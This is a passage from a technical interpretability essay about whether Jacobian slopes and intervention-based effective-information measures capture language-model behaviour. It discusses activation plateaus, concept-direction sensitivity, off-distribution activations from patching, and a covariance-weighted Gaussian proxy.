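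When Shinkle and Heimersheim held the MLP outputs constant along the path, the plateaus disappeared, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The plateaus also became flatter with each layer between the change and the measurement. So a Jacobian across many layers is more likely than one across a single layer to be small at most activations and large at a few. On a plateau, the Jacobian correctly predicts that a small disturbance has little effect, but it doesn't show that there is a boundary beyond the plateau.

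Random directions can also hide a few sensitive ones. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so on average a random direction has only 1/768 of its squared length along any particular one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that by one measure, the most sensitive directions they tested had up to 70 times the effect of the least sensitive. They compared directions associated with a concept, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two such directions, and modelled the response by

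w₁|d₁|ᵖ + w₂|d₂|ᵖ

Here d₁ and d₂ are the amounts of disturbance along the two directions, w₁ and w₂ are their sensitivities, and a plateau ends when the sum reaches a fixed level. An exponent p of 2 corresponds to a linear network, in which JᵀJ determines the size of every response. The exponent was close to 2 for random directions but averaged 2.4 for pairs of concept directions, with a median of 2.3. The result held in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

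At p = 2.3, a disturbance that evenly mixes two equally sensitive directions must be about 5% larger than one along either direction alone to reach the edge of the plateau. If the same formula held for a mixture of 100 directions, the disturbance would have to be 35% larger. No Jacobian can reproduce this difference, but the measurements were made at the edge of the plateau, and a Jacobian may still describe much smaller disturbances well.

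A researcher could find the range in which the slopes hold by adding random disturbances of a chosen size to an activation and rerunning the model. If the linear approximation is accurate, the average squared change in the output equals the variance of the disturbance in each dimension times the total gain. With 100 disturbances, the standard error of that average is at most about 14%, even if a single direction has all the gain. The test would take 100 extra forward passes for each activation, but a researcher could run it on a sample of prompts before relying on the slopes.

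### Activations that no prompt produces

This evidence limits how far slopes can replace interventions over a wide range, but such interventions may be the wrong choice for a trained network. If real prompts only give the tanh unit inputs between 0.8 and 1, its output is practically constant in use. The proxy, which is near zero, then describes the unit's role better than an EI of 2.8 bits. But if half of all prompts give inputs near −1 and the other half near 1, the unit passes on one bit, and the proxy is still close to zero on every prompt. The flat regions with sharp boundaries in language models suggest that the second case may be common.

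Maximum-entropy interventions would mostly produce activations that never occur in the model's normal operation. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations resist disturbances better than random ones of the same length. Different groups of natural activations also stay separate in the network, while synthetic activations generally end up in a shared region. An EI estimate from random activations could therefore understate how well a network distinguishes the states it normally enters.

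Making artificial activations more realistic is difficult. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from components that a sparse autoencoder had found in real ones. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break activations into simpler parts. The artificial activations still did not have plateaus like those around real activations.

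Activation patching avoids part of the problem by using values from real prompts, but the patched component may not fit the rest of the network's state, which comes from a different prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) tested three common kinds of intervention, including one that shifts activations by the average difference between two conditions. All three produced activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples are from one another.

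That distance can be harmless if it lies in directions the later layers ignore. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls it "pernicious" if the intervention activates a hidden pathway that gives the expected answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use. The paper points out that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

An intervention that stays close to a natural activation can still activate a hidden pathway. Suppose that in normal use exactly one of two units is on, and a third unit turns on only if both are. The third unit is then always off. Setting the first two at random gives their connection to the third an EI of 0.81 bits, although the network never uses that connection. Switching on whichever of the two is off, the smallest possible intervention, also turns on the third.

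The disturbances in the Gaussian proxy have a similar weakness, because they are equally large in every direction. If the natural activations around the current one vary along 100 of 4,096 dimensions, only 2.4% of the disturbance's variance lies along those dimensions. A researcher could instead give the disturbances the covariance Σ of natural activations and calculate

½ ln det(I + JΣJᵀ/σ_ε²)

where σ_ε² is the variance of the assumed noise. A Gaussian distribution has maximum entropy for a given covariance, so this would still be a form of local EI. Estimating Σ requires activations from many prompts, however, and it would have to describe the variation around the current activation, because a covariance over all prompts also includes the jumps between plateaus.
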